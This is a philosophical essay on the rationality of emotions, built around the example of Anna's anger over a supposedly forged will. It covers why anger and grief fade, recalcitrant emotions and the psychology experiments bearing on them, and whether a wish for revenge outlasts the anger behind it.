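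He illustrates the idea with two friends who see the same online post suggesting that a third friend is engaged. Both are envious, but only one has to decide whether to pay for an expensive engagement party. If Fritz's proposal is right, that friend's envy might be unwarranted while the other's is warranted, even though the cost of the party has no bearing on whether being engaged is enviable. Similarly, Anna might need stronger evidence for her anger if she were deciding whether to ruin Ben's career than if she were only fuming at home. Her practical situation would affect how sure she had to be, but it would not be evidence that Ben was innocent.

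Yudkowsky has also argued that an emotion is rational when it rests on true beliefs. Taken strictly, this is too demanding, because it would make Bashir irrational for responding sensibly to misleading evidence. It is also too lenient, because the woman who panics at bunnies may have no false beliefs about what bunnies can do. In *Emotion, Attention, and Reason*, Peet and Pitcovski describe a man who bursts into a rage because his seat belt does not click in. He is right about the seat belt, but his rage is still absurd. The AI researcher John Wentworth wrote in 2025 that emotions make claims, and this view seems to fit the case better. The man's rage would amount to a claim that something outrageous had happened, which is false even though his beliefs about the seat belt are true.

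Some philosophers reply that emotions can also be useful or harmful, and that a rational person would take this into account. In a dissertation described in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Lee successfully defends dissertation* (2026), Eunhong Lee argues that there are more kinds of reason for emotions than participants in the current debate recognise. Moller thinks panic may be fitting before mortal combat, but that it would still be rational to take a pill that blocks it in order to fight better. An abused wife may have a practical reason to sustain fitting anger that would otherwise subside too soon. Peet and Pitcovski doubt that episodes of emotion such as grief respond rationally to practical considerations at all.

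Anna does not need to settle this dispute. Her doctor's warning about her heart may give her a good reason to take up swimming or see a therapist to try to become less angry, and doing so would be means-rational. But the warning does not change whatever justification her anger gives her for wanting Ben to suffer.

### Why anger and grief fade

Emotions often fade while the reasons for them remain, which we might not expect if emotions respond to reasons. Suppose that Ben did forge the will, never apologised and still lives in their father's house. A few years later, Anna is hardly angry, although everything she was angry about is still true. In *Do Reasons Expire?*, Marušić describes how his grief over his mother's death passed almost entirely, although nothing about her death had changed.

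Peet and Pitcovski present the puzzle as a short argument. A reason for an emotion does not stop being a reason just because someone has felt the emotion for a while. If a person has an undefeated reason for an emotion, she rationally ought to feel it. So Anna ought to stay angry for as long as she has her reason, which could be the rest of her life.

Some cases of fading are easy to explain. Moller was very upset in sixth grade when Jeff Wheeler did not invite him to his birthday party, but he no longer cares about the party, so his lack of anger is not puzzling. An apology can also explain fading. Na'aman reports Pamela Hieronymi's view that to resent someone is to protest against a threat that his past wrong still poses, and that an apology can remove the threat. Neither explanation applies to Anna, who has received no apology and still thinks the forgery was a serious betrayal.

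Moller argues that when emotions fade in cases like this, it is often not because they have stopped fitting the situation. Anger is useful because it alerts people to new wrongs, and it can do this only if it subsides in between. Someone who became furious with her parents at the age of ten and stayed that way could not get any angrier when they did something worse. Moller compares her to an alarm that can't be reset after it goes off. Anger therefore tends to fade whether or not anyone has righted the wrong.

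Moller compares the fading of grief to the way people respond to large numbers of deaths. Nobody feels a thousand times worse about ten thousand deaths than about ten, but it would be silly to conclude that each further death matters less. Our capacity for feeling is limited, and he thinks it is just as misguided to look for a justification for grief's fading. Christopher Howard similarly argues in *Forever fitting feelings* (2023) that in many realistic cases our fitting feelings remain fitting until we die. Moller does not conclude that widows should grieve forever, because their practical reasons to recover may outweigh the fittingness of continued grief.

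Na'aman responds that whether an emotion is fitting also depends on how long it has lasted. A moderately funny joke may deserve a laugh, but it may not be fitting to be amused by it all week. He thinks grief, anger and regret can likewise become less fitting the longer they last. In his view, a mourner's reason for grief is still the death, but whether the death is a reason for her to grieve depends on background conditions, including whether she loved the person who died and how long she has already been grieving. The duration of her grief is not itself a reason to stop.

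Moller replies that a joke loses its novelty, whereas a great loss can remain just as bad. He imagines a new parent whose joy has worn off after a few weeks. Months later, the parent is crushed when a journal rejects his article, but then he sees his baby and is intensely happy again. If he had used up his reasons for joy the first time, his renewed happiness would be unfitting, which is hard to believe. Moller also asks why grief should fittingly fade after about three months rather than two hours or ten years. He suspects that three months seems reasonable only because people's grief lasts about that long.

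Peet and Pitcovski have a more promising reply, because they can accept that the reasons for grief and anger never go away. They deny that a person who has an undefeated reason for an emotion must always feel it. In an example they take from Jane Friedman, a woman stands outside Grand Central Station counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. She sees and hears much that would support new beliefs, but she is not irrational if she doesn't form them, and she would lose count if she tried. Evidence requires a response, at most, while she has it in mind. Peet and Pitcovski say the same about reasons for emotions. Practical considerations cannot make grief unfitting, but they can be good reasons to think about something else. Soon after a death, the bereaved need to think about their loss to reorganise their lives. Later, other things need their attention, so they think about the loss less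 often and are sad less often.

They explain similarly why the feelings also weaken. A climber notices that the bolts holding her rope are rusty, then that the rope is fraying, and finally that the rock is crumbling under her hands. She is right to become more frightened each time, because she sees more reasons for fear. Shortly after a death, a mourner has many aspects of her loss in mind at once, but later she tends to think about only one or two at a time.

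This explains much of what happens to Anna. If she rarely thinks about the will because she is busy with her work and her daughter, she is not failing to respond to her reasons. Her fury may also be entirely warranted if it suddenly returns when a cousin mentions their father's house at Christmas.

But suppose Anna goes over the whole story one evening. She still thinks it is the worst thing anyone has done to her, yet she feels almost nothing. Inattention cannot explain this. Peet and Pitcovski hold that the warranted strength of an emotion depends on the reasons a person is attending to, so they would apparently have to agree with Moller that Anna feels less than her reasons warrant. Fritz (2025) argues in *A Permissive View of Fitting Emotional Change* that both diminished and resurgent emotions can fit an object that has not changed, which might avoid this result. Anna could then be calm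 one evening and furious the next without making a mistake, but she could learn less from fit about how she ought to feel than it first seemed. Even on this view, she could not infer from her calm that the forgery was less serious than she used to think.

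## Why do some emotions outlast the beliefs that supported them?

A woman on a rollercoaster can be terrified even though she knows the ride is safe. She has read the inspection report, watched full trains come back all morning, and let her daughter ride before her. Similarly, Anna accepts the handwriting expert's report and tells her cousin that the will is genuine, but she is still furious with Ben the next morning.

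Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists even though the person believes its object lacks the feature that would make the emotion fitting. Jones (2012), in *Response to Nancy Daukas*, describes a continuum from phobias to everyday emotional lag, as when someone stays angry after realising that her anger rested on a mistake. According to a post on the iCog blog, a passenger who panics at take-off but calms down on remembering that flying is safe is arguably not on this continuum. He would be if he kept telling himself he was safe but stayed afraid. Hume's longing for the fruit is an easy case because it stops once someone corrects his mistake about the fruit.

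Some emotions only seem recalcitrant. Anna may now be angry about something else, such as Ben's refusal to show her the will for a year, and her new belief does not conflict with that anger. Or she may not be quite sure of her new belief. Pendoley (2023), in *Stubborn emotions, stubborn beliefs*, imagines someone who has just checked that the stove is off but once came home to find the last knob still on. He has reason to believe it is off and also some reason to worry. The rider could likewise point out that rollercoasters occasionally kill people. That might make slight fear fitting, but she is terrified, and she thinks the risk is far too small to justify terror.

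### Contradiction or illusion

If emotions are judgements, as Solomon held, Anna judges that Ben wronged her and also judges that he did not. People contradict themselves, but they often fail to notice, and they usually give up one of the judgements when someone points it out. Anna can describe the conflict herself, yet it persists. Crediting her with two opposed judgements seems to make her more confused than she is. Armitage (2025), in *Preparing for the worst*, reports Patricia Greenspan's version of this objection, which relies on Donald Davidson's principle that we should interpret people as being as rational as possible. Grzankowski (2020), in *Navigating recalcitrant emotions*, adds that recalcitrant emotions are common, whereas most beliefs change easily in response to new information. The exceptions are often beliefs tied to a person's identity, and he doubts that many people's identities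 depend on whether a glass bridge over a canyon is safe.

Perceptual theories avoid the contradiction by comparing Anna to someone who still sees the half-submerged stick as bent. But on that comparison, she seems to have done nothing wrong. Her friends will think she ought to stop being angry with a man she believes is innocent, whereas nobody thinks the stick ought to stop looking bent. Grzankowski says that an optician who finds that a patient is long-sighted has found that the patient's eyes work badly, not that what the patient sees is inappropriate.

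Brady (2009), in *The irrationality of recalcitrant emotions*, presented this as a dilemma: judgement theories imply that people like Anna are more irrational than they are, and the simpler alternatives imply that they are less so. Grzankowski thinks that Tappolet's appeal to the plasticity of emotions misses the point. A person can consistently notice that her emotional system works badly and leave it alone, but being angry with someone while judging him innocent does seem inconsistent. Sometimes the belief, rather than the emotion, needs correcting.

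Pendoley mentions one defence of the judgement theory, Nussbaum's suggestion that people switch between the two judgements and never make both at once. This may describe Anna on a bad day, when she half believes the old story again, but it doesn't fit the rider, who can be terrified while reciting the safety record. Judgement theorists could also say that Anna makes one of the judgements without knowing it. Grzankowski argues in *The real trouble with recalcitrant emotions* (2017) that they can avoid the charge of contradiction, but only by accepting that a great many of our thoughts and judgements are hidden from us, which he finds implausible.

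Pendoley defends judgement theories more directly. She points out that emotions usually do follow beliefs. A student who thinks she has failed a crucial exam goes from fear to relief when she learns that she passed, and a man who is angry because he thinks you stole his car will often calm down when he finds it where he parked it. Visual illusions, by contrast, persist when people learn the truth. Pendoley also argues that beliefs can be as hard to change as emotions. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read in a series of reports about a warehouse fire that there were cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where it started. They later read that there had been no paint or gas. More than 90 per cent remembered the correction and said they accepted it, but 90 per cent still drew on the paint and gas when answering questions about the fire.

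Unlike Anna, the participants in that study may not have noticed that they were contradicting themselves, so Pendoley turns to a study by Batson (1975). Batson gave people an article, supposedly suppressed by a newspaper, which reported proof that the New Testament's writers knew Jesus was not the son of God. Some of the Christian participants said they believed the article, and then expressed a stronger belief in Jesus's divinity than before. This is closer to Anna's situation but still differs from it, because a believer might accept that archaeologists had found documents saying this and think the documents were wrong. Later researchers have also had trouble reproducing the general effect, in which contrary evidence strengthens a belief, though Pendoley notes that they have often confirmed a milder tendency to rate evidence more highly when it agrees with what one already thinks.

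If she is right, ordinary people sometimes make contradictory judgements, so we can't reject judgement theories merely for attributing such judgements to them. It would not follow that emotions are judgements. Her view would also make Anna's lingering anger a fairly serious but common lapse.

### A separate system

None of this explains why an emotion should persist. In *Modularity, and the psychoevolutionary theory of emotion*, Griffiths (1990) argued that some emotional responses are "affect programs", sets of evolved reactions that occur in all cultures. According to the iCog post, his list contains surprise, fear, anger, disgust, sadness and joy. A partly separate system appraises the situation and triggers the reaction, and it can classify something as dangerous when the processes that form beliefs have not. On this account, the rider stays afraid because the height and the drop trigger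 the program, and the triggering system cannot use the information in the inspection report.

Majeed, in *What Not to Make of Recalcitrant Emotions*, connects this with the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's account of two routes to an emotional reaction. A quick route runs from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, to the amygdala. A slower one passes through the cortex and involves conscious experience of the stimulus. Someone who sincerely believes that she isn't afraid of snakes may therefore be startled by one before she can judge what it is. Majeed notes that the quick route doesn't require a conflict with a judgement, since it can produce fear in someone who has no opinion about the snake. The quick route explains how conflicts can arise, but not what is wrong with a person who has one.

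Anna's anger fits this account less well. Somebody told her about the forgery; she didn't see or hear it herself. Griffiths allows that beliefs can set off an affect program too, but if a belief started her anger, it is less clear why a belief cannot stop it. Perhaps her anger now has other triggers. After a year of brooding, Ben's voice on the telephone may be enough to set it off, whatever she thinks about the will. If so, she should get angry when he rings but not when she reads the expert's report, which she could check.

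The iCog post suggests that emotions are recalcitrant to the extent that beliefs cannot affect them, and cites an experiment by McRae and colleagues (2012) in support. The experiment compared emotions caused by what people perceived with emotions caused by how they thought about an event. Participants who tried to calm themselves by thinking differently had more success with the emotions caused by thought. If this holds outside the laboratory, Anna should be able to reason away her anger more easily than the rider can reason away her fear. Jealousy is harder for the theory to explain. Griffiths counts it among the emotions that beliefs can influence, yet people are often jealous of a partner's friend while believing that nothing is going on. An emotion that beliefs can influence may therefore still persist when they contradict it.

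### What is irrational about it?

Bennett Helm and Michael Brady both look for a milder fault in the emotion than contradiction. Helm thinks emotions involve a passive kind of assent. Someone who fears a growling dog is committed to being relieved when it leaves and to wanting not to be bitten, and together these attitudes amount to valuing her safety. Anna's anger similarly commits her to resenting Ben's good luck and welcoming an apology, and those commitments clash with her judgement that he did nothing. Grzankowski objects that we know of no other attitude that conflicts only halfway with judgement. Believing and asserting conflict with it more strongly, and hoping and imagining don't conflict with it at all. *In defense of the argument for emotional assent* (Dunkley Smith, 2018) argues that only such an assent can explain why recalcitrant emotions are irrational, but the argument succeeds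 only if there is no other good explanation.

On Brady's account, an emotion prepares a person to act and inclines her to believe that the situation is as the emotion presents it. Anna scans Ben's remarks for fresh insults and braces herself for a quarrel. By her own judgment this effort is wasted, and she is also inclined to believe something she has already rejected. Armitage replies that an inclination to do something irrational isn't itself irrational. A person watching a campfire may feel a brief urge to put a hand in it. If he doesn't act on the urge, he deserves no criticism, and someone who boards an aeroplane despite his fear may even deserve praise. Grzankowski makes a similar point about visual illusions, which also incline us to believe what we know to be false.

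Another proposal is that a recalcitrant emotion goes against the balance of a person's reasons, as weakness of will does. *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?* (Benbaji, 2013) describes Jane, who was bitten by a dog as a child and cannot stop fearing a puppy she knows is harmless. According to *Emotional Recalcitrance*, a call for papers from Synthese, Benbaji thinks that such an emotion rests on a partial reason which the person's overall judgement outweighs. Jane has a partial reason for her fear, since dogs do bite. Anna had one for her anger while all she knew was that Ben had been secretive. Once she accepts that there was no forgery, it is hard to say what partial reason she still has for being angry about one.

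Sabine Döring concludes that merely having a recalcitrant emotion is not irrational. On her view, Anna is irrational only if she lets her anger influence what she does or how she reasons. If she reports Ben while believing that she shouldn't, she acts against her own judgement. If she lets the anger influence her reasoning, Döring thinks, she judges again that he wronged her, and so contradicts herself.

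Armitage agrees that the trouble can lie in the reasoning, but denies that it has to involve a contradictory judgement. Emotions typically prompt people to work out what to do. A frightened passenger may plan his way to the emergency exit without judging that the aeroplane will crash. He only has to "accept" that he is in danger, which means treating it as true for the purpose of making plans. Accepting what one does not believe is often sensible. A man planning building work may treat the highest estimate as the real cost so that he doesn't run out of money, and a lawyer treats her client as innocent because that is her job. The passenger has no such reason, since he believes he is safe and the planning would get him nothing he wants.

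This account fits Anna's sleepless nights rather well. She lies in bed composing a letter to Ben's employer and choosing which of his lies to mention first. If asked, she would say that the will was genuine, but every sentence of the letter assumes it was forged. On this account, the irrationality also occurs where anger is most likely to influence her aims, because planning comes between what she feels and what she says she believes.

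Armitage considers someone who has a practical reason to keep planning how to avoid a harmless dog, because the planning calms him. He concedes that this person is rational, but says that he is now managing his fear and no longer reasoning from it. The reply is consistent but narrows the claim, and in practice Anna might be unable to tell whether she is drafting the letter from anger or to get to sleep. Armitage also rejects the suggestion that such people are only fantasising, as one might about winning the lottery, because the passenger actually tightens his seat belt.

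The rider is a harder case for him because she may be too frightened to plan anything. Armitage, like Döring, finds nothing irrational in her terror. Grzankowski does, and his explanation doesn't depend on what she goes on to do or think. A judgement violates its norm if it is false, and an emotion does if it is unfitting. Anna is angry but judges that Ben did not wrong her. If he did wrong her, her judgement is false, and if he did not, her anger is unfitting. At least one of the two must therefore violate its norm, and she can work this out without knowing anything about the will. Grzankowski calls this principle "Misfit".

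This account explains why only some combinations of emotion and belief are a problem. Anna can consistently be angry with Ben and judge him a kind man, because kind people sometimes wrong their sisters. The account also avoids the dilemma, since Anna need not make two opposed judgements, and her emotion is subject to a norm that has no counterpart for visual appearances. Grzankowski thinks the account might also apply to desires. Suppose a desire is fitting only when its object is desirable. Then someone who wants to tear up a first edition of *Crime and Punishment* and sell the pages, while believing that this is not desirable, has either an unfitting desire or a false belief. Followers of Hume would reject the assumption about desires, so this extension cannot settle whether a belief about worth can count against Anna's wish for revenge.

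But being certain to violate a norm is not always irrational. Someone who has written a long book may believe every sentence in it after checking them all, and also believe that a book of that length must contain a mistake. At least one of her beliefs must be false, yet many philosophers think she is perfectly reasonable. (Pendoley uses the example for a different purpose, to show that conflicting beliefs can be rational.) Grzankowski could reply that the writer has thousands of beliefs and no idea which one to drop, whereas Anna has only two attitudes to choose between. That seems right, but it means that the certainty of error doesn't fully explain what is wrong with Anna. Part of the problem is that she knows where to look for the mistake and has good evidence about which attitude is at fault.

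### When the emotion is right

A conflict between an emotion and a belief does not by itself show that the emotion is at fault. Majeed imagines a tourist on safari who is afraid of the lion in front of him but wrongly believes it is tame. He may scold himself for his fear, even though it is serving its purpose. Xiang (2025), in *Why Some Recalcitrant Emotions Are Not Irrational*, argues that a recalcitrant emotion is not irrational when it is fitting and the belief that conflicts with it is false. The person should still resolve the conflict, but by changing the belief.

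Ben might have forged the will and bribed the handwriting expert. Anna doesn't suspect the bribe and accepts the expert's report, but she stays angry. On Xiang's view, her anger is not irrational, because Ben did forge the will. That is plausible if her anger comes from something she noticed but didn't think through, such as the way Ben hurried the solicitor out of the house. Jones holds that emotions can correct poor evaluative judgements because they do not always agree with them.

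It is much less plausible if her anger has just not worn off yet. Then it fits only by luck, because she would have been just as angry if Ben had been innocent. In the terms Fritz used for the two angry co-workers, Anna's anger is fitting in both versions of the story, but it is warranted only in the version with the solicitor, where she has grounds for it that she has overlooked. Armitage discusses a dog lover who is frightened of a rottweiler with a record of attacks and yet can't help believing that no dog is dangerous. He knows about the attacks, so his fear is a response to evidence that he disregards in his belief, and Armitage agrees that the belief is the irrational part.

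Anna cannot tell which of these situations she is in just from the fact that she is still angry, but she can ask what her anger is a response to. If she goes back over the year and finds the incident with the solicitor, she has a reason to get a second opinion on the will. If she finds only that she is used to being angry, she has no reason to doubt the report.

### What happens when people learn that the danger is over

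Psychologists have tested whether a new belief is enough to end a fear. In a conditioning experiment, participants see two pictures, one of which sometimes comes with an electric shock, until they react more strongly to that picture. The experimenter then tells them that there will be no more shocks, a procedure called instructed extinction. If belief controls the reaction, the stronger reaction should be gone the next time they see that picture.

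In *A potential pathway to the relapse of fear?*, Luck and Lipp (2015) told participants that no more shocks would come and removed the shock electrode, which made the message hard to doubt. Two bodily signs of fear fell immediately. Participants no longer sweated more at the picture that had come with shocks than at the other picture, and no longer blinked harder at a sudden noise while looking at it. But they still rated it as less pleasant. The new belief had ended their preparation for a shock but not their dislike. The dislike was not obviously a mistake, since a picture can be unpleasant because of what it recalls, but an aim could easily rest on a dislike of that sort.

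Even the bodily results vary. In *Instructed extinction differentially affects the emotional and cognitive expression of associative fear memory*, Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2012) found that the instruction removed the difference in sweating and in how much people expected a shock, but did not remove the stronger blink. Many researchers regard the blink as the better measure of fear, because people also sweat when they are alert. So this experiment supports Griffiths's idea of a partly separate system, while Luck and Lipp's result is evidence against it.

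The evidence is mixed on whether the separate system resists new beliefs more when the danger is an ancient one. Hugdahl and Öhman reported in 1977 that telling people the shocks were over abolished their reactions to circles and triangles but not to snakes and spiders. Atlas and Phelps (2018), in *Prepared stimuli enhance aversive learning without weakening the impact of verbal instructions*, told participants that a different picture now predicted shocks. Their sweating switched to the new picture immediately, even when the pictures showed snakes and spiders. Together, these experiments show that a belief can by itself stop much of a newly learned fear. They are weaker evidence about a fear held since childhood or a year of anger.

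Research on reappraisal, which means thinking differently about a situation to change how one feels about it, covers more emotions. *Dealing with Feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) combined 306 experimental comparisons of ways to manage emotions. Reappraising the situation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, which would put the average person who did it ahead of about 64 per cent of those who did not. Taking a different perspective, such as that of a detached observer, had an effect of 0.45. Distraction had an effect of 0.27, and trying to suppress the feeling itself had no effect.

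These effects are modest, and it is doubtful how much changes of belief contributed to them. A participant who tells himself that the blood in a photograph of an injured man is paint may not believe it. Distraction, which changes no beliefs about the situation, worked nearly as well as reappraisal. *A multi-country test of brief reappraisal interventions on emotions during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wang, Goldenberg, Dorison and colleagues, 2021) reports a later and much larger experiment, in which 21,644 people in 87 countries and regions were randomly assigned to one of two kinds of reappraisal or to a control group. Some learned to interpret their situation differently, and others to look for something good that might come of it. Both methods reduced negative emotions by similar amounts. Someone can look for good in a pandemic without thinking it any less dangerous, so people may feel better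 without finding any reason to think their fear was mistaken.

Phobias are the most stubborn cases, and many people who have one readily say that their fear is excessive. The usual treatment is exposure, in which the patient stays near the feared thing until the fear declines. *Psychological approaches in the treatment of specific phobias* (Wolitzky-Taylor, Horowitz and colleagues, 2008) combined 33 randomised trials. Patients given exposure improved by about one standard deviation more than untreated patients, and by about half a standard deviation more than patients given a placebo. Exposure also worked better than other active treatments.

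Exposure may reduce fear partly by changing beliefs, because it gives patients a great deal of evidence. A woman who thinks she will suffocate in a lift, and then rides in one for two hours without suffocating, has much stronger evidence against her prediction than a leaflet could give her. *One vs five sessions of exposure and five sessions of cognitive therapy in the treatment of claustrophobia* (Öst, Alm and colleagues, 2001) reports a trial with 46 patients. Some had exposure, in one session or five. Others had cognitive therapy, in which the therapist helps patients examine and correct their frightening thoughts about enclosed places. About four in five patients in each treatment group improved substantially, compared with fewer than one in five on a waiting list.

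Talking about the thoughts worked about as well as facing the situation, although groups of a dozen or so are too small to rule out a real difference. The trial also doesn't prove that new beliefs caused the improvement, because patients who felt a little braver may have started using lifts between sessions, and that practice could have reduced their fear. It is also unclear what they believed before treatment. A patient may sincerely say in the therapist's office that lifts are safe, then stop believing it when the doors close. Her fear would then depend on her belief, and treatment would have to help her keep believing that lifts are safe while she is in one.

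Something similar may be true of Anna. She believes that Ben is innocent while she is reading the expert's report, but she may be less sure when he walks into the room. If so, rereading the report at home will do little to ease her anger. She might do better to meet Ben with the will on the table and see whether she stays convinced while he talks.

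## If the emotion changes, does the aim change with it?

Suppose Anna and Ben go through the will together, and by the end of the afternoon she is no longer angry. If she wanted him to suffer because she was angry, she may stop wanting that too. But people also get angry because of what they already want, and if that is what happened to Anna, her wish could easily outlast her anger.

### Desires that come before emotions

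Elizabeth Radcliffe, in an article about Hume for Philosophy Press, imagines a mother who fears that kidnappers have killed her child. The police call to say they have found him unharmed in a park, and her fear turns to joy. The news could change her emotion this way only because she already loved him, and it doesn't change that love. If he is late home from school the next day, she will probably be frightened again.

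Reisenzein (2009), in *Emotional Experience in the Computational Belief–Desire Theory of Emotion*, defends a general theory of this kind, in which an emotion is a reaction to the apparent fulfilment or frustration of a desire. If Mary wants a politician called Schroiber to win an election, she hopes he has won while she is unsure of the result. She is happy once she is certain that he has, and disappointed if she expected him to win and hears that he lost. Reisenzein thinks the desire and the factual belief are enough for her happiness, though many theorists would add that she must also judge the result to be good for her.

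He also describes how strong the emotion will be. Let b be how probable someone thinks an outcome is, from 0 to 1, and d be how much she wants it, negative if she wants to avoid it. She feels fear when d is negative and b is between 0 and 1, and the fear grows with the size of d × b. Suppose the mother's d for her child's death is −10 and she thinks there is an even chance he is dead. The product is −5, so she is very frightened. The phone call reduces b to 0 and her fear disappears, but d is still −10.

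One kind of belief does end a desire on this theory. Reisenzein assumes that the mind automatically drops a desire once the person believes it has come true. In *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) list a similar principle among the dogmas that philosophers of desire tend to take for granted: nobody can desire what she thinks is already the case. If this is right, Anna would stop wanting Ben to suffer once she believed he had suffered enough. But that belief would give her no reason to think she had been wrong to want it, just as Schroiber's win gives Mary no reason to regret supporting him.

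### Where Anna's wish could have come from

On Reisenzein's theory, some desire must lie behind Anna's anger, but not necessarily a desire that Ben suffer. He explains indignation by a wish that others comply with a social or moral norm. Anna wanted Ben to deal honestly with the family, came to believe that he had not, and became angry. When the expert persuades her that the will is genuine, her anger should go, while her wish for honesty remains and turns out to have been satisfied all along. This explains her anger but not why she wants revenge.

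Her anger may have produced that wish. The psychologist Nico Frijda thought of emotions as states of readiness for action, and the philosopher Andrea Scarantino has argued that each type of emotion has its own goal, such as safety for fear. On views like these, Anna may have had no wish to harm Ben until she became angry, and getting ready to strike back was part of becoming angry. If the will is genuine, her anger has no basis, and neither does an aim that came with it.

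Hume's view was slightly different. He thought hatred always brings a desire for the hated person's misery, but only because human nature happens to work that way. He saw no contradiction in a creature that hated people and wished them well. The difference matters when the emotion ends. If wanting Ben to suffer is part of Anna's anger at him, she cannot stop being angry and still want it in the same way. If the desire is only an effect of her anger, it can outlast the anger, as a dent in a car outlasts the crash.

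Alternatively, Anna may have wanted Ben to suffer long before their father died. He was the favourite, and since they were teenagers she has enjoyed seeing him fail. The story about the will gave her a respectable reason to be angry with him and a way to hurt him. In that case, the expert's report takes away her justification but not her wish, so she will probably look for another. Within a week she may be furious about how Ben speaks to their mother, and a month later about money he borrowed twenty years ago.

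Anna may instead have had a more general wish that anyone who cheats her family should suffer for it. Together with her belief about the will, this would lead her to want Ben to suffer, even without anger. Reisenzein (2015) makes a comparable suggestion about pity and guilt, which he traces to beliefs and desires that people derive from special kinds of desire. If Anna's wish for Ben to suffer arose this way, she should drop it once she accepts that he did not cheat anyone, even if she is still angry the next morning. If Ben did forge the will, she should still want him to suffer after her anger has faded.

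Suppose a drug stopped Anna feeling angry but changed none of her beliefs. If her anger supports her wish, the wish should go too. If the wish comes from her views about people who cheat, she should still want Ben to pay, but calmly. Reisenzein's theory allows for such a drug. He thinks a mechanism in the brain compares new beliefs with existing desires and produces the feeling. Mary could therefore want Schroiber to win, learn that he had won, and feel nothing because a drug had blocked the mechanism.

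Bennett Helm thinks that valuing something consists in a pattern of connected emotions and desires, so he would not accept that either the emotions or the desires have to come first. Anna's anger about the will is one part of her hostility, and the expert's report shows that this anger has no basis. If the rest of her hostility also depends on the supposed forgery, she should give up all of it, but if she has other grounds for the rest, her aim could survive in a weaker form.

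These theories conflict less than they seem to. Reisenzein accepts that emotions cause actions, and he reports that Frijda described the mechanisms of emotion as detectors of what is relevant to a person's concerns. So Frijda also thought that people care about things before they have emotions about them. Both could say that Anna cared about honesty, believed that Ben had been dishonest, became angry, and then wanted to hurt him. In the mother's case, love leads to fear, which makes her want to stay by the phone. When the police ring, her love remains, but she loses the fear and the wish it caused.

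Whether the aim changes with the emotion therefore depends partly on whether Anna's hostility is more like the mother's fear or the mother's love. A flash of anger is like the fear because it depends on a belief about something that happened. If Anna's hostility has hardened into hatred, it may be more like the love, in which case no single fact about the will would remove it.

### What started an aim and what sustains it

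Anna could easily misjudge which of these stories is true of her. If she finds new complaints about Ben after the report, that is some evidence of an older hostility, particularly if she wants him to suffer just as much as before although the new offences are far smaller. But it isn't conclusive, because his other faults may not have seemed worth mentioning when she thought he had forged the will, and some of them may be serious.

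She may learn more from her first reaction to the report. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) says that people feel displeasure when something they want becomes less likely, roughly in proportion to how much they want it and how far the probability falls. He also distinguishes positive desires from aversions. Someone who wants a delicious meal is delighted to get it and disappointed to miss it. Someone who dreads missing a flight is anxious until she knows she will catch it, and then relieved.

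The expert's report makes it much less likely that Anna will see Ben ruined. If she has wanted this since childhood, she should be disappointed and stay disappointed. If instead she minded having a brother who would cheat her, she should be relieved. She may well feel both at first, because she won't stop wanting revenge as soon as she reads it. She might also be disappointed only because she has told forty relatives that he is a forger.

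This reaction is mainly evidence about how her wish began, and something else may sustain it now. She has to ask what she wanted before she heard about the will to learn how the wish began, and whether it would disappear if only her anger did to learn what sustains it. The two causes can differ, as when someone starts a campaign out of anger and continues it out of pride. Or Anna may have resented Ben as a child and then stopped caring for years, until the story about the will revived her old wish to see him fail. Her anger may then be the only thing sustaining the wish, even though it didn't create it.

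She could test this by going over the whole story while she is calm. If she stays calm and still wants her brother to suffer, something other than anger is probably sustaining the wish. Just checking whether she still wants revenge on a calm day is less reliable, because a person can be angry with someone for years without feeling angry every minute, and her wish may depend on her being disposed to get angry whenever she thinks of him.

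Suppose it turns out to be pride, and she wants revenge as much as ever after reading the expert's report. If she still appeals to the forgery to justify revenge, her friends can point out that she is making a mistake. If she says she needs no justification and simply wants Ben to suffer, they can tell her she would never have wanted this without a false belief. That is uncomfortable to learn, but it doesn't show that she has a reason to give up her aim unless aims need something in their favour, which many followers of Hume deny.

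### Rats that have to taste the drink again

In animals, experimenters can more cleanly separate what started a want from what sustains it, because they can change an animal's state and watch what it does. Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and others did this with hunger and thirst. In a study by Dickinson and Dawson, hungry rats learned to press a lever for either sugar solution or food pellets, and the experimenters then made them thirsty instead. The solution is more useful to a thirsty rat, but the rats that had worked for it pressed no more than those that had worked for pellets, unless they had earlier consumed both rewards while thirsty.

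The same thing happens when a need disappears. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, gave 32 rats a flavoured drink, half while thirsty and half after they had drunk all the water they wanted. While thirsty, all the rats then learned to press a lever for the drink. Before the test, the experimenters let half of each group drink as much water as they liked and kept the other half thirsty. As in Adams and Dickinson's experiment, the lever produced nothing during the test.

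Among rats that were no longer thirsty, those that had only ever had the drink while thirsty pressed 107 per cent as often as in their last training session, even though they should have had little reason to press. Those that had once tried the drink when they were not thirsty pressed only 40 per cent as often. The two groups that were still thirsty pressed 53 and 66 per cent as often. Each group had only eight rats, but Lopez and colleagues found a similar effect when rats worked for two different drinks by pressing a lever and pulling a chain. Once the rats were no longer thirsty, they did less of whichever action earned the drink they had previously tried in that state.

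On the usual interpretation, this is another case of incentive learning. The rats came to value the drink highly by having it while thirsty, and they still wanted it when they were no longer thirsty, until they had some experience of drinking it in that state.

The rats did not always need to have tasted the exact solution before. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a version in which newly thirsty rats adjusted immediately when the sugar solution was very weak. Dickinson and Balleine's explanation was that weak sugar solution tastes much like water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives.

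The post also describes an experiment by Balleine in which rats that had learned to press a lever while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but did not go to the tray where the food used to arrive. Apparently, being full changed their behavior only near the food. Dickinson noticed something similar in himself on holiday in Sicily, where he ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

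Beliefs may still be able to change what an animal or a person wants. The rats knew what the lever would bring, but they had no way of knowing how much they would value the drink when they were not thirsty, and nobody could tell them. A friend could have warned Dickinson that watermelon would now make him gag, and he would probably then have looked for something else.

Still, the rat experiments suggest how Anna's aim could outlast her anger without any older hostility or pride. She came to value Ben's ruin while she was furious, and she may have had no occasion since then to learn how much she values it when calm. If she sees him humiliated at a family dinner, she may be surprised to get no satisfaction from it and to want it to stop. No rat experiment shows that revenge works like this, but she should take the possibility seriously before spending another year on her campaign.

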